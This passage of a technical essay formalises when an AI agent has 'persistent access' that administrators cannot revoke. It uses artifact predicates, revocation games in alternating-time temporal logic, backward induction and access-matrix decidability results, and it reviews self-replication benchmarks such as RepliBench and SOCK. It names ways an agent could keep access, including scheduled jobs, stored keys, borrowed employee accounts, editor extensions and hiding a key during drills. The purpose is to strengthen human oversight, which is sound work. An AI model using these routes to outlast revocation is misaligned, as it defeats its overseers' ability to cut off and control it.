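A predicate that tests only whether the agent can log in now misclassifies the middle three rows. It is true when only T is left, although that access will soon expire, and false when only K is left, although the agent can return whenever it chooses. An administrator who deletes T and J but leaves K would therefore confirm that the agent is locked out while it can still get back in.

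### The artifact definition

One way to avoid this mistake is to look for the artifacts themselves. On the artifact definition, an agent has persistent access if at least one artifact of a listed type exists and no current grant covers it:

persistent(s) = ∃a ∈ Artifacts(s) : type(a) ∈ List ∧ ¬∃g ∈ Grants(s) : covers(g, a)

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∈ means "in". Artifacts(s) is the set of access artifacts in state s that the agent created or can use. List is the set of artifact types the designer has chosen to look for, such as tokens, keys, accounts and scheduled jobs. Grants(s) is the set of authorisations on record, and covers(g, a) is true if grant g is in force in state s and permits the agent to have artifact a.

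Suppose the agent's only grant allows it one token for the server until noon. At 11:30 the grant covers T but not J or K, so the predicate is true. If someone then deletes J and K, the predicate becomes false. At noon the grant expires, and the predicate becomes true again if T is still there.

The main advantage of this definition is that the verifier can check it from a single state, without information about how the artifacts got there, what the agent intends, or what the administrator would do about them. With 2,000 artifacts and 300 grants, it makes at most 600,000 comparisons, which is trivial for a computer. To check a plan, it works out which artifacts exist after each step and evaluates the formula again. If the plan's second step creates J, the verifier can reject the plan and name J as the reason, so people know what to change.

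The definition also works when only K is left. An agent that can't log in today still has persistent access, because K is on the list and nobody has authorised it.

### Where the artifact definition goes wrong

The definition makes mistakes in both directions, as five situations after the agent's task has ended show:

| Situation | Persistent on the artifact definition? | Should it count? |
|---|---|---|
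| J is still running and nobody approved it. | Yes | Yes |
| T has expired, but a copy remains in a file. | Yes | No, because the server will refuse it |
| An administrator approved a nightly backup job, but nobody recorded the approval. | Yes | No, because people want the job |
| The agent installed an extension in a code editor that issues new tokens, and the list omits extensions. | No | Yes |
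| J is still running, and an old grant lets the agent schedule any job it likes. | No | Yes |

Expired tokens could far outnumber the verifier's other findings. If agents complete 50 tasks a day, each task leaves one token in a file, and the company clears these files once a week, the verifier may report up to 350 expired tokens. Someone reading through them all may miss J.

The obvious repair is to require that the server would still accept the artifact. The predicate can still be evaluated from a single state, but the model must now correctly describe how the server treats old tokens. If the real server accepts an expired token in exchange for a new one, but the model represents it as rejecting all expired tokens, the repaired predicate will miss real access. Ding and colleagues propose restricting use instead, so that a stored record may influence an action only under a current, unrevoked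 authority. Under this rule, an expired token can stay in its file, provided that some mechanism reliably stops the agent from using it.

The backup job triggers a false alarm because the model's record of approvals is incomplete or out of date. The formula can compare artifacts only with the grants in the model, but people approve things in conversations and emails, or let an approval lapse while they still rely on the job. Recording more approvals would reduce these false alarms, but recording them too broadly would cause missed detections. A grant to "schedule jobs on the server", for example, permits J as well as a backup. To distinguish the two, the grant has to specify what a job may do and when it must end.

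Omissions from the list are more dangerous because they trigger no alarm. Even specialists revise their lists. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *TA0003 Persistence Mappings*, which uses an older version of ATT&CK, includes a technique called "Browser Extensions". MITRE has since widened it to "Software Extensions", which also covers extensions to code editors. A designer who had copied the older entry would have missed an agent that installed a code editor extension, and coding agents routinely work with these editors.

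An agent can sometimes regain access without creating a new object. It may use an employee's existing account, which MITRE lists as a persistence technique. A verifier that checks only whether the account has a grant will find the employee's grant and pass the account. It must check who can use the account as well as who owns it. A running program may also keep a connection open after its token is gone, and a search of stored objects won't find that connection.

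A designer can flag every stored object that the agent has created or changed, except types shown to be harmless. This catches persistence mechanisms that nobody anticipated, as long as they leave some trace in the modelled state and the list of harmless types is right. It also flags much ordinary work. An agent that repairs a server may change hundreds of files, many of which could hide a program that starts automatically.

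None of these repairs accounts for how hard the access is to remove. A forgotten token that an administrator could delete in seconds counts the same as a key on a machine that nobody knows about. Informally, people reserve "persistent" for something closer to the second case, so the revocation-survival definition depends on whether any permitted attempt to end the access is guaranteed to work.

### Installation and survival in AI benchmarks

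Researchers who test AI systems for persistence can likewise check whether the agent installed a mechanism for keeping its access, or interrupt that access and see whether the access survives.

The best-known test is *RepliBench*, which the UK AI Security Institute introduced in April 2025 to measure whether AI agents could copy themselves across the internet. It has 20 evaluations, each made up of several tasks, in four areas: obtaining a model's weights, replicating onto new computers, obtaining resources, and persistence. The persistence evaluations measure survival against human opposition, meaning whether an agent can maintain access to its new computers and avoid coming back under human control "for extended periods".

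The example persistence task in the institute's announcement is closer to a test of installation. The agent has to build a command-and-control system across a network to a fixed specification. Such a system lets one computer direct many others. A scorer can compare the result with the specification without trying to remove the system. The announcement doesn't mention any attempt to cut off the agent's access during the task, and building the system to specification would not by itself show that an agent could keep its access if someone tried to cut it off.

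The institute first tested seven models. Given ten attempts per task, the best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on their hardest variants. Models did well at dealing with cloud computing providers, but struggled to set up robust, lasting copies of an agent from scratch.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. Across all four areas combined, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%. Models were still better at obtaining computers and money than at replicating onto computers and maintaining access to them. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

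The institute warns that the tasks are simplified, and that passing all of them doesn't guarantee that a model could replicate itself in the real world. It mainly wants to use failures as evidence that a model lacks a necessary ability. Testing installation is reasonable for that purpose, since an agent that can't set up a scheduled job can't use one to get back in. But the agent might still have access through an existing account, so a failure rules out only some ways of keeping access.

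*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a smaller benchmark, scores installation explicitly. It ranks persistence from level 0, where nothing outlives the program that started it, to level 5, where the mechanism sits in the hardware or in the software that runs virtual machines. Its tests go no higher than level 2. One task requires a hidden background process that keeps running after its parent has finished, which is a weak test of survival. Another requires a scheduled job that restarts the agent at regular intervals, but a job that restarts a harmless script also passes, so an agent can succeed without keeping access to anything. A monitoring program records what happens, but nobody tries to remove the job.

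Eight models each attempted five tasks, two of which involved persistence, and succeeded in 26 of the 40 attempts. The benchmark's overall score is even less informative about persistence than this success count, because it also rewards speed, stealth and low use of resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks and scored 7.58, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and scored 52.76.

The levels rank mechanisms by type, not by how hard they are to remove. An administrator who knows about a scheduled job at level 2 may be able to delete it with one command. Deleting it achieves little if K can recreate the job from another machine, but the job is at level 2 in either case.

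*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to measuring survival. In an earlier version, an agent could keep its service available by expanding it in place. The new version adds an automated process that periodically scales down the agent's services to reclaim resources, and checks whether the agent replicates itself under this threat. These interruptions are predictable, whereas an administrator trying to remove the agent could also search for its copies and change tactics after a failed attempt.

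## Defining persistent access as survival of revocation attempts

Unlike the artifact definition, the revocation-survival definition depends on whether people can remove the agent's access. It models the agent as playing a game against a revoker, the party entitled to end that access. Access is persistent in a state if the revoker has no strategy that, within k operations, guarantees that access is absent for the next h steps.

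A strategy is a rule that specifies the revoker's next operation after every possible history. It can include instructions such as "if the job comes back, search the second machine". A strategy guarantees a result if it produces that result whatever the agent does.

### Writing the definition as a formula

The operators F and G describe a single trace, but a game has many possible traces. Older logics add the quantifiers "on some trace" and "on every trace", but neither captures revocation. "Access ends on some trace" is true of almost any agent, since the agent could delete its own keys, and "access ends on every trace" is almost always false, since the revoker could do nothing.

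Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, developed a logic for the case in between, where some players choose their moves and the others may do anything. It is usually called ATL, and it has this notation for what a group of players A can bring about:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the players in A can enforce ψ. They have strategies that make ψ true on every trace that can result, whatever the other players do.
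- ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ψ, with nobody in the brackets, means that ψ is true whatever anyone does.
- Aψ means that the players in A cannot avoid ψ. It is short for ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩¬ψ.

The definition also needs a limit on the revoker's effort. Alechina and Logan (2018), in *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource*, write ⟨⟨A^b⟩⟩ when the players in A may use only strategies that cost at most b. If each of the revoker's turns costs 1, including a turn spent waiting, the revocation-survival definition is

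persistent(k, h) = ¬⟨⟨revoker^k⟩⟩ F ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ G≤h ¬access

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. G≤h ¬access means the agent has no access now or in the next h steps. The empty brackets require this to hold whatever anyone does. The part beginning ⟨⟨revoker^k⟩⟩ F means the revoker can force the system into a state where that requirement is met, using at most k operations, and the ¬ in front means the revoker cannot.

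The empty brackets mean that access must stay absent without further work by the revoker. If we put the revoker in the brackets, the revoker may keep working throughout the h steps. Suppose a firewall rule blocks the agent for one step at a time. The revoker can keep the agent out by renewing the rule, so access is not persistent under this weaker version. It is persistent under the original version if h is 1 or more, because access returns as soon as the renewals stop.

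### Three deletions in the right order

In the earlier example, the agent can log in with token T, job J issues a new T whenever T is missing, and the agent can use key K to recreate J. Suppose the revoker and the agent's side take turns, with each turn counting as one step. The revoker deletes one object or waits. The agent's side then restores everything it can. The agent recreates J if K remains, and J issues T. A pair of turns takes a minute, so T will not expire during a short attempt. Let h be at least 1.

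The revoker can end access with three operations:

| Operation | Left after the operation | Left after restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Delete K | T and J | T and J |
| Delete J | T | T |
| Delete T | Nothing | Nothing |

No revocation attempt with two operations ends the agent's access. Restoration never removes anything, so two deletions leave at least one of the three objects. If T is left, the agent still has access. If only J is left, J issues a new T on the next turn. If only K is left, the agent recreates J, which issues a new T. Access is therefore persistent for k = 2 but not for k = 3.

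The three deletions have six possible orders, and only this one works. If the revoker deletes T first, for instance, J replaces it and the operation is wasted.

This definition avoids some of the artifact definition's errors. If only an expired copy of T remains and the server refuses it, the agent has no access and the predicate is false. If the agent has installed an extension that issues new tokens, the predicate can detect that access even if nobody put extensions on a list. But this works only if the model includes the extension and what it does.

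### How each parameter can reverse the verdict

The formula has no truth value until someone has fixed the operations the revoker may use, k, h, what the revoker knows, how the agent may respond, and which right "access" refers to. The table changes the example in one respect at a time:

| Change to the example | Operations needed | Persistent for k = 2? | Persistent for k = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
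| None | 3 | Yes | No |
| The revoker can rebuild the server, which removes T and J together. | 2 | No | No |
| The revoker cannot reach the second machine, where K is. | No number is enough | Yes | Yes |
| h is 0, so access need only be absent at one moment. | 1 | No | No |
| The revoker knows only that K is on one of two machines. | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| The agent can also recreate J while it is logged in with T. | No number is enough | Yes | Yes |
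| The right at stake is to order goods from 20 suppliers in the company's name. | 20 | Yes | Yes |

**Permitted operations.** What counts as one operation matters most when agents pass access on. If an agent has given tokens to eight helper programs, revoking all access takes one operation when the revoker can cancel a token together with everything derived from it, and nine when each token must be cancelled separately. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which helpers lose their authority without a separate instruction. But Ding and colleagues found that research on agents has largely not addressed cascading revocation of this kind, so a modeller should not assume that the single operation exists.

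The parameter k should be the number of operations the revoker can complete before the harm occurs. If people have five hours to respond and each operation takes two hours, k is 2.

The modeller also has to choose k in advance, which can matter in a model with infinitely many options. Suppose the agent can make any number of copies of a key at the start, but none later. A revoker who deletes one copy per turn will always finish eventually, but no k chosen beforehand is sure to be enough. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2016), in *Game-Theoretic Semantics for Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, study a version of ATL in which the players announce a finite time limit before they start. They prove that it agrees with ordinary ATL whenever each state has finitely many possible next states. In such a model, if the revoker can be sure of finishing, some fixed k is enough.

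If **the length of the absence, h,** is short, the test misses slow ways of regaining access. Suppose J ran only on the first of each month. Deleting T on the second would then keep the agent out for weeks, so that single operation would be enough if h were a week, but not if h were two months.

It may be better to count h in the agent's actions than in hours, since one agent may take ten actions in an hour and another ten thousand. Ding and colleagues similarly describe a limit on the number of unauthorised operations, which holds however fast the agent works.

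The revoker's strategy may depend only on what the revoker can observe. A revoker who can't tell which of two machines holds K may have to search both, which adds an operation.

**The agent's responses.** In the original example, T lets the agent log in but not create jobs. If T also let the agent recreate J, T and J would restore each other. Even after K is gone, the revoker could delete only one of the two per turn, and the other would replace it. This one extra permission raises the number of operations needed from three to infinity, although the stored objects are the same.

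Deleting T, J and K ends the agent's ability to log in, but it may not end the agent's ability to commit the company to a purchase. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but that at common law a third party may still rely on the authority the agent appears to have. A supplier who deals with the agent in good faith, and has not heard of the revocation, can hold the company to the order. If the agent can reach 20 suppliers by email, the revoker must notify all 20. A specification that refers only to "access" leaves unclear whether it covers the ability to log in, the ability to commit the company, or both.

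### One plan for every attempt, or a reply to each

On the revocation-survival definition, access is persistent if the agent has a suitable reply to each revocation attempt. A more demanding definition would require one plan that works against all of them. Let r stand for a revoker's strategy within the limit of k operations and a for an agent's strategy. Let survives(r, a) be true if the revoker never reaches a state in which access is gone for h steps. The two conditions are then

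∀r ∃a survives(r, a)

∃a ∀r survives(r, a)

where ∀ means "for every". In ATL, the upper condition means that the revoker cannot avoid the agent's access surviving. The lower one means that the agent can enforce it. Game theorists call a party with the second kind of power α-effective, a notion that *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) builds on. An agent with one plan for every attempt also has a reply to each, so the lower condition implies the upper one.

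In the T, J and K example with k = 2, both conditions are true. The agent's plan of restoring whatever is missing works against every revocation attempt with two operations.

The two conditions always agree in a finite game where the players take turns and see everything. We can show this by marking each state for the revoker or the agent, working backwards from the states in which the game has ended, which we mark for the winner. On the revoker's turn, we mark the state for the revoker if some move leads to a state marked for the revoker, and for the agent if every move leads to a state marked for the agent. The same rule applies to the agent's turns with the roles reversed, so every state gets exactly one mark. If the revoker cannot guarantee success from the starting state, that state is marked for the agent. Whatever the revoker does, the agent then always has a move to another state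 marked for the agent, and those moves form a single plan that beats every attempt.

This is a version of Zermelo's theorem, which was originally about chess. *On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir, 2016) extends it to all finite two-player games with alternating moves and complete information, showing that either one player can force a win or both can avoid losing. Revocation has no draws, because access either survives or does not, so one side can force a win. A more general theorem, cited in *Determinacy in Discrete-Bidding Infinite-Duration Games* (2019), covers infinite turn-based games with a very wide class of goals.

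The two conditions can differ if the players move at the same time. Suppose the agent moves its only key to machine A or machine B while the revoker wipes one of them. The key survives if they choose different machines. The revoker cannot guarantee success and the agent cannot guarantee survival, because neither knows which machine the other will choose. Alur and colleagues use a one-step game with the same structure to show that the two conditions differ.

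Hidden moves have the same effect. If the agent chooses a machine for the key first but the revoker cannot see which one, neither side can guarantee the result it wants. A revoker that can see the choice wipes that machine.

The possible traces do not show which of these situations people are in. Alur and colleagues give an example in which one player sets a variable x and another sets y. In one version the second player chooses y without knowing the new value of x, and in the other they can make y depend on it. Both versions allow exactly the same traces, but the second player can keep x and y equal only when they know the new value of x. A modeller with a complete record of administrators' and agents' moves may therefore still not know what either can enforce, because that also depends on who could see what when they moved.

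The two conditions can agree even when both sides move simultaneously. According to *From local to global determinacy in concurrent graph games* (2021), they agree if each step, taken alone, is a contest that one side or the other can always win. For example, the timing makes no difference if the revoker deletes J while the agent is reading a file.

A specification that forbids persistent access is safer if it counts access as persistent whenever the agent has a reply to each revocation attempt. This definition covers the case of machines A and B, where people cannot be sure of ending the agent's access. The more demanding condition would miss that case because the agent cannot be sure of keeping its access either.

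However, the weaker condition may be too cautious. Goranko and colleagues point out that ATL tests what a side can enforce by, in effect, making that side move first in every round and letting its opponent reply. The revoker is treated as if the agent learns of each operation just before it happens. That is realistic if the agent can read the administrators' messages or has a copy of their response plan. Otherwise, a revoker who acts unpredictably may do much better than the test result suggests.

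Suppose the agent must move its key every round and the revoker picks a machine at random each time. The revoker then has a 50% chance of success per round, whatever the agent does, and the key has about a 0.001 probability of surviving ten rounds. The access still counts as persistent for every k, since the agent might guess right every time. A designer who finds this unreasonable can replace the guarantee of success with a minimum probability of success, such as 0.99. Access is then persistent for k = 6, where the revoker succeeds with probability 0.984, but not for k = 7, where it succeeds with probability 0.992.

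### Least revocation cost

Instead of choosing one k, a verifier can report the smallest k for which access is not persistent:

cost(s) = the smallest k such that persistent(k, h) is false in state s

If no k is large enough, the cost is infinite. Otherwise, it is the lowest worst-case cost among the strategies that are certain to revoke access, where the worst case is the agent replying in the way that raises the cost most. In the example the cost is 3. It falls to 2 after the revoker deletes K, to 1 after J, and to 0 after T.

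The number of revocations needed to remove the agent's access also rises as the agent builds up that access. It is 1 with T alone, 2 with T and J, and 3 with all three objects. If a specification requires this number to stay at 2 or below, the verifier can accept the step that creates J and reject the one that creates K. A yes-or-no predicate with k = 2 would reject the same step, but people can also see from the number that the agent was already close to the limit.

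The number of operations needed to revoke an agent's access is a crude measure of how persistent that access is. Suppose one agent has ten tokens that administrators can delete in a minute each, and another has one key on a supplier's machine, which the supplier takes two days to remove. The first agent's access takes more operations to revoke, but the second agent keeps its access for far longer. Adding up the hours each operation takes would rank the second agent's access as more persistent. *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (2015) notes that there are several ways to define the cost of a strategy, so a specification should state which one it uses.

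Using less of one resource sometimes means using more of another. In the example, the revoker can delete K and J and then wait up to an hour for T to expire. This takes one fewer deletion, but about an hour instead of three minutes. Alechina and Logan's logic can handle both resources because each limit lists an amount for every resource. A limit of three deletions and five minutes allows the fast strategy, and a limit of two deletions and 90 minutes allows the slow one. With a limit of two deletions and five minutes, the access is persistent.

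The reported cost may be too low if the model includes a revocation operation that people can't actually perform, or omits one of the agent's responses.

### Modelled attempts, drills and real attempts

Access is not persistent if one revocation strategy works against every reply, so showing that access is persistent means ruling out every strategy. Either result can be shown only in a model, because a verifier can try all the replies there but not on a live system.

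When a verifier finds that deleting K, J and T in that order always works, it has proved that access is not persistent for k = 3 in the model. The proof applies to the real server only if the model includes every way of restoring access. If the verifier checks a single attempt and that attempt fails, it has proved only that this attempt is not guaranteed to work, and a different attempt might be.

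In a live revocation drill, people try to revoke access to the real system while an agent, or a human expert playing its part, tries to keep it. A successful attempt shows only that the method worked against the responses the agent made that day, while a failed one proves that the method isn't guaranteed to work, since a single response that preserves access is enough to refute a guarantee. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a drill of this kind that uses one simple revocation strategy, periodically scaling down the agent's services. The access of an agent that survives this drill may still be easy to end by other means.

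Drills are most useful for correcting the model. If T reappears after the third deletion, the server has some way of restoring access that is missing from the model. Drills also show how long each operation takes, which helps people choose a realistic k. But a drill is a poor test if the agent makes no effort to keep its access. It may have no reason to use K that day, or it may recognise the drill and save K for later.

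In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) prove that their revocation procedure is safe, assuming among other things that the system records or conservatively covers every path by which the old authority could act. They also ran a program in which an agent had scheduled an action before someone tried to stop it. The action still went through in two runs where they only cancelled the task and in one where they only withdrew the authority behind it, which shows that neither measure is sufficient alone. The action failed in two more runs, where they withdrew the authority and also made the receiving end refuse requests that relied on it. Without the proof, these two successful revocations would be weak evidence, and because the tests involved no outside service provider, they do not show how a real one would behave.

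We learn even less about persistence from a real revocation attempt during an incident, because nobody chose the conditions. Suppose an administrator deletes J and then T, and the agent stays out for a month only because it happens not to use K. Its access was still persistent for k = 2. Suppose instead that an administrator deletes T every time the agent logs in, and the agent is still there after a hundred deletions. That access was not persistent even for k = 3, because a different choice of three deletions would have removed it.

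To determine whether access was persistent, an investigator must therefore reconstruct what else the revoker could have done. The record of the revocation attempt is evidence about the moves available to each side, but the conclusion still depends on a model of those moves.

### The choice of revoker

Whoever chooses the revoker can determine whether an agent counts as having persistent access. If the revoker has no operations, every agent that can log in indefinitely has persistent access, and so does every employee. If the revoker can switch off every computer in the world at once and keep them off, no agent does. Critics can fairly object that a predicate this flexible measures the revoker more than the agent.

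The usual way to deal with such freedom is to fix a standard. A company could define a reference revoker and use it for every agent it checks:

- Two administrators are on duty and have eight hours.
- They can delete accounts and tokens, replace keys and rebuild any machine that the company owns.
- They cannot touch machines that belong to anyone else.
- They can see the company's own logs and nothing more.
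- They must keep the payment service running at least 99% of the time.

Verdicts about different agents are then comparable, because they differ only when the agents' access differs. People can still argue about the standard, but they can do it once, before they know which agents it will stop.

The reference revoker should be no stronger than the people who would have to revoke access, even on a bad day. If the company has two administrators on weekdays and none on Sundays, a reference revoker with two administrators produces the wrong result on Sundays, when nobody can end an agent's access until Monday, even if the agent has only one ordinary token. This access counts as persistent, although the agent has done nothing unusual, because the overseers cannot remove it in time. The company can fix this by having an administrator on duty on Sundays.

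The list must also include only operations that work. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends that organisations be able to revoke an agent's credentials promptly, and warns that agents that start other agents create complex chains of authorisation. If nobody has tried to revoke such a chain in practice, the reference revoker should not be able to revoke one.

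A standard that fixes the revoker should specify who the administrators are, how much time they have and what they start with, while the model tracks which of their powers remain. An agent could make its access harder to remove by taking away the administrators' right to delete accounts, and the verifier will miss this if the model gives them that right in every state. In the game structures that Alur and colleagues define, the moves available to each player depend on the state. In one of their examples, a process can set a variable to true at any time. In a variant, it can do so only after another process has acted, and that restriction alone takes away its power to make the variable true at the next step.

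The payment service must keep running because the administrators could otherwise end any access to the company's systems by shutting them all down. A single strategy must both end the access and keep the service running, since the administrators may be able to do either one but not both. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) studies conditions of this kind, in which one strategy must reach a goal and also keep a long-run average above a threshold. It shows that checking the two requirements separately does not, in general, determine whether one strategy can meet both.

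### Redundancy that people want

Engineers build many systems to survive the loss of their parts. A backup service may run in five data centres and restart itself when a machine fails. If the revoker has to shut down each copy separately, and the copies do not replace one another, ending the service's access takes five operations. Under the revocation-survival definition with k = 3, the service has persistent access, so a specification that forbids persistent access would forbid the service.

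This problem affects fewer systems than one might expect, because well-designed redundancy protects a service against accidents and still lets its owner stop it. If one central setting controls all five copies, the revoker can end the access with a single operation by changing that setting. The definition then distinguishes the service from an agent with five copies that nobody controls. A service is harder to revoke if its owner must visit five data centres to stop it, and the owner may want to know that.

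Some access will still be both persistent and legitimate. A company may deliberately make its emergency system hard to switch off, so that an intruder cannot do so. The predicate cannot recognise this, since it describes only what the parties can bring about and not what anyone has approved. The specification therefore needs a separate condition:

forbidden(s) = persistent(k, h) ∧ ¬authorised(s)

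authorised(s) should mean that a current grant permits the agent to have access that the reference revoker cannot end within k operations. Permission to log in is not enough, because almost every agent starts with permission to do something, and the specification would forbid very little if any such permission counted as authorisation for persistent access.

It also matters which grant the access depends on. Zhu and Wang describe a worker program that two people have independently authorised to act. If one of them withdraws permission, deleting the worker would destroy work that the other still wants, but the worker should not keep acting under the withdrawn permission. They propose recording which sets of grants would each be sufficient, and letting the worker continue only after it has switched to a set that does not include the withdrawn grant. In a model with such records, the worker's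 continued access is authorised only if it depends on the remaining grant.

Keeping the two conditions separate also makes clear that authorising access does not make it easier to remove. If the company later withdraws its approval of the emergency system, authorised(s) becomes false at once, but the revoker still cannot end the access within k operations. People who approve persistent access should therefore know its least revocation cost before they agree, because removing the access will take at least that much if they change their minds.

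## Computing whether access can be revoked

The least revocation cost depends on every strategy the revoker might use and every reply the agent might make. If the model is finite, a verifier can find the cost without listing all of these. It starts from the states where the agent has permanently lost access and works backwards, a method game theorists call backward induction.

### Backward induction on T, J and K

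The artifacts in the earlier example, token T, job J and key K, have eight subsets. Because the agent's side restores what it can after each of the revoker's turns, the revoker only ever faces four of them:

| Artifacts present | After restoration | Deletions still needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 |
| T | T | 1 |
| J, or T and J | T and J | 2 |
| K, or T and K, or J and K, or all three | All three | 3 |

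To compute the last column, the verifier first finds the states in which access is permanently lost. Four subsets lack T, but three of these contain J or K, so restoration brings T back. Access is therefore permanently lost only in the empty subset. Alur and colleagues give an algorithm for ATL that evaluates formulas in this order, from the innermost part outwards.

The verifier then builds a set W of states from which the revoker can force success:

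- At the start, W contains only the empty subset.
- In round 1 it adds T, because deleting T leaves nothing.
- In round 2 it adds T and J, because deleting J leaves T, which is already in W.
- In round 3 it adds all three artifacts, because deleting K leaves T and J.
- In round 4 there is nothing to add, so the verifier stops.

The round number in which a state enters W is the fewest deletions needed to revoke access from that state. If the verifier also records the deletion that put each state into W, those records give the revoker's strategy, which is to delete K, then J, then T. The right deletion depends only on which artifacts exist now, so administrators can use the records as a lookup table. If somebody recreates J partway through, the administrators look up the new state and continue from there.

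In a larger model the agent may have several replies, so a state where the agent moves is added to W only if every reply leads into W. *Games on Graphs* (Giannetti, 2024) gives the proof that this procedure finds every state from which the revoker can win.

The method can therefore prove that no number of deletions is enough. In the variant where T and J restore each other, round 1 adds nothing to W, so W never grows beyond the empty subset. Someone who simulated revocation attempts one by one would see only failures and could not tell whether a longer attempt would succeed.

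### Why the number of states explodes

Giannetti gives the running time of backward induction as O(|V| + |E|), where |V| is the number of states and |E| is the number of possible moves. Each state includes whose turn it is. Doubling both the states and the moves roughly doubles the running time. To achieve this, the verifier can check only the moves that lead into a state when it adds that state to W.

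The computation is difficult because the model is so large. Each artifact is either present or absent, so n artifacts have 2ⁿ subsets. Twenty artifacts have about a million subsets, and fifty have about 1.1 quadrillion, which would take a computer 36 years to check at a million a second. The company with 2,000 artifacts has about 10⁶⁰² subsets, whereas the artifact definition needed at most 600,000 comparisons for the same company. Recording more about each artifact adds more states. If an artifact can be absent or on any of three machines, 20 artifacts have about a trillion states.

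The verifier can often avoid checking every subset of artifacts. If ten tokens are interchangeable, it needs to track only how many are left, which gives 11 possible values instead of 1,024 subsets. It can also check unrelated artifacts separately. If ten servers each have their own T, J and K, the verifier can check eight subsets per server instead of about a billion combinations, then add up the costs to get 30. This is valid only if no artifact in one group can restore an artifact in another.

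Alur and colleagues' algorithm can also represent sets of states as logical formulas. With 50 artifacts, the formula "K is absent" covers about 560 trillion subsets. But in some models the formulas become enormous, so this doesn't remove the problem in general.

### The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman result

Backward induction also requires a finite number of states, but an access matrix can keep growing as people and programs create accounts and files. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that some questions about such matrices are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case.

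In this model, a system has a fixed list of commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then performs a fixed series of operations, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. A command leaks a right if it puts the right into a cell of the access matrix that did not contain it just before. The question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can leak a given right.

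The proof uses Turing machines, which are imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. No algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues show how an access matrix can imitate any of these machines:

- Each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
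- The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has over itself.
- The subject at the machine's current position has another right over itself, which represents the machine's current state.
- Each of the machine's rules is a command, or a pair of commands, that replaces these rights with new ones. If the machine runs past the last cell, a command creates another subject.

The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always tell whether a right can leak could therefore also tell whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do. Harrison and colleagues also show that, for some fixed list of commands, no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting matrix.

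A verifier for access matrices must therefore either restrict the systems it accepts or sometimes fail to give an answer, though one can still prove that a particular server is safe.

### Restrictions that make the question decidable

If no command can create anything, the matrix has finitely many possible contents, so an algorithm can check them all. Harrison and colleagues show that this problem is among the hardest solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, so it probably takes exponential time and may be impractical.

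They also show that the question is decidable if every command performs a single operation. This condition is too restrictive for most real systems, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* reports that Harrison and Ruzzo later proved that the question remains undecidable when nothing can be deleted or destroyed, even if each command checks at most two rights. It becomes decidable if each command checks only one.

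Deletion matters in a subtler way, because deleting a right can make it possible to leak that right. Under the 1976 paper's definition, a command leaks a right whenever it puts the right into a cell that lacked it just before. If the right is already in the only cell that a command can fill, somebody has to delete it before it can leak. The paper's proof for single-operation commands ignores deletions on the ground that deleting a right can never help anyone leak it. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li identify this error and repair the proof, so the result stands.

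They argue that "before" should refer to the starting state instead. Suppose an administrator deletes an agent's right to log in and a scheduled job restores it. The restoration is a leak under the 1976 definition but not under the alternative, because the agent had the right at the start. It would be a leak under both if the verifier took the state after the deletion as the starting state.

### The take-grant model

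A system can allow unlimited creation and still be easy to check if its rules are simple enough. According to *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented such a system in 1976, the same year as the undecidability proof. This is the take-grant model. It represents a system as a graph, in which an arrow from x to y carries the rights that x has over y. Bishop lists four rules for changing the graph:

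- Take: if x has the "take" right over y, x can acquire any right that y has over a third party.
- Grant: if x has the "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x has over a third party.
- Create: x can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up its own rights over y.

Suppose an agent can take rights from a helper program, the helper can take rights from a backup account, and the backup account can log in to a server. The agent takes the helper's right to take from the backup account, then uses it to take the backup account's right to log in. The agent can now log in to the server, although nobody gave it that right directly.

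A program can find such routes without trying every sequence of rules. Subjects connected by "take" or "grant" arrows can share all their rights if they cooperate, whichever way the arrows point, so the program can treat each connected group of subjects, which Bishop calls an island, as a unit. It then checks whether certain chains of arrows through passive objects connect the island that can pass a right to the agent with an island that can obtain the right. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph. A similar linear-time test shows whether the agent can steal the right, meaning acquire it without any original holder granting it to anyone.

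In the standard take-grant model, the "remove" rule lets subjects give up only their own rights. No subject can revoke another's rights, so the model's fast test cannot show whether an administrator could take away the agent's access.

Revocation has a comparable shortcut in simple cases. We can draw an arrow from each artifact to every artifact it can restore, so the example becomes K → J → T. The shortcut assumes that no restoration needs more than one artifact, that the agent's side restores everything it can after each deletion, and that the revoker deletes one artifact at a time. The revoker must then delete the artifacts that give access and every artifact that can restore them, directly or through others. If the arrows among these form no loop, the revoker can finish by following the arrows and deleting each artifact once. If they form a loop, the revoker can never finish. A computer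 can check 2,000 artifacts for loops almost instantly, without examining their 10⁶⁰² subsets. The shortcut fails if one operation can remove several artifacts at once, as rebuilding a server does.

### How leakage differs from survival of revocation

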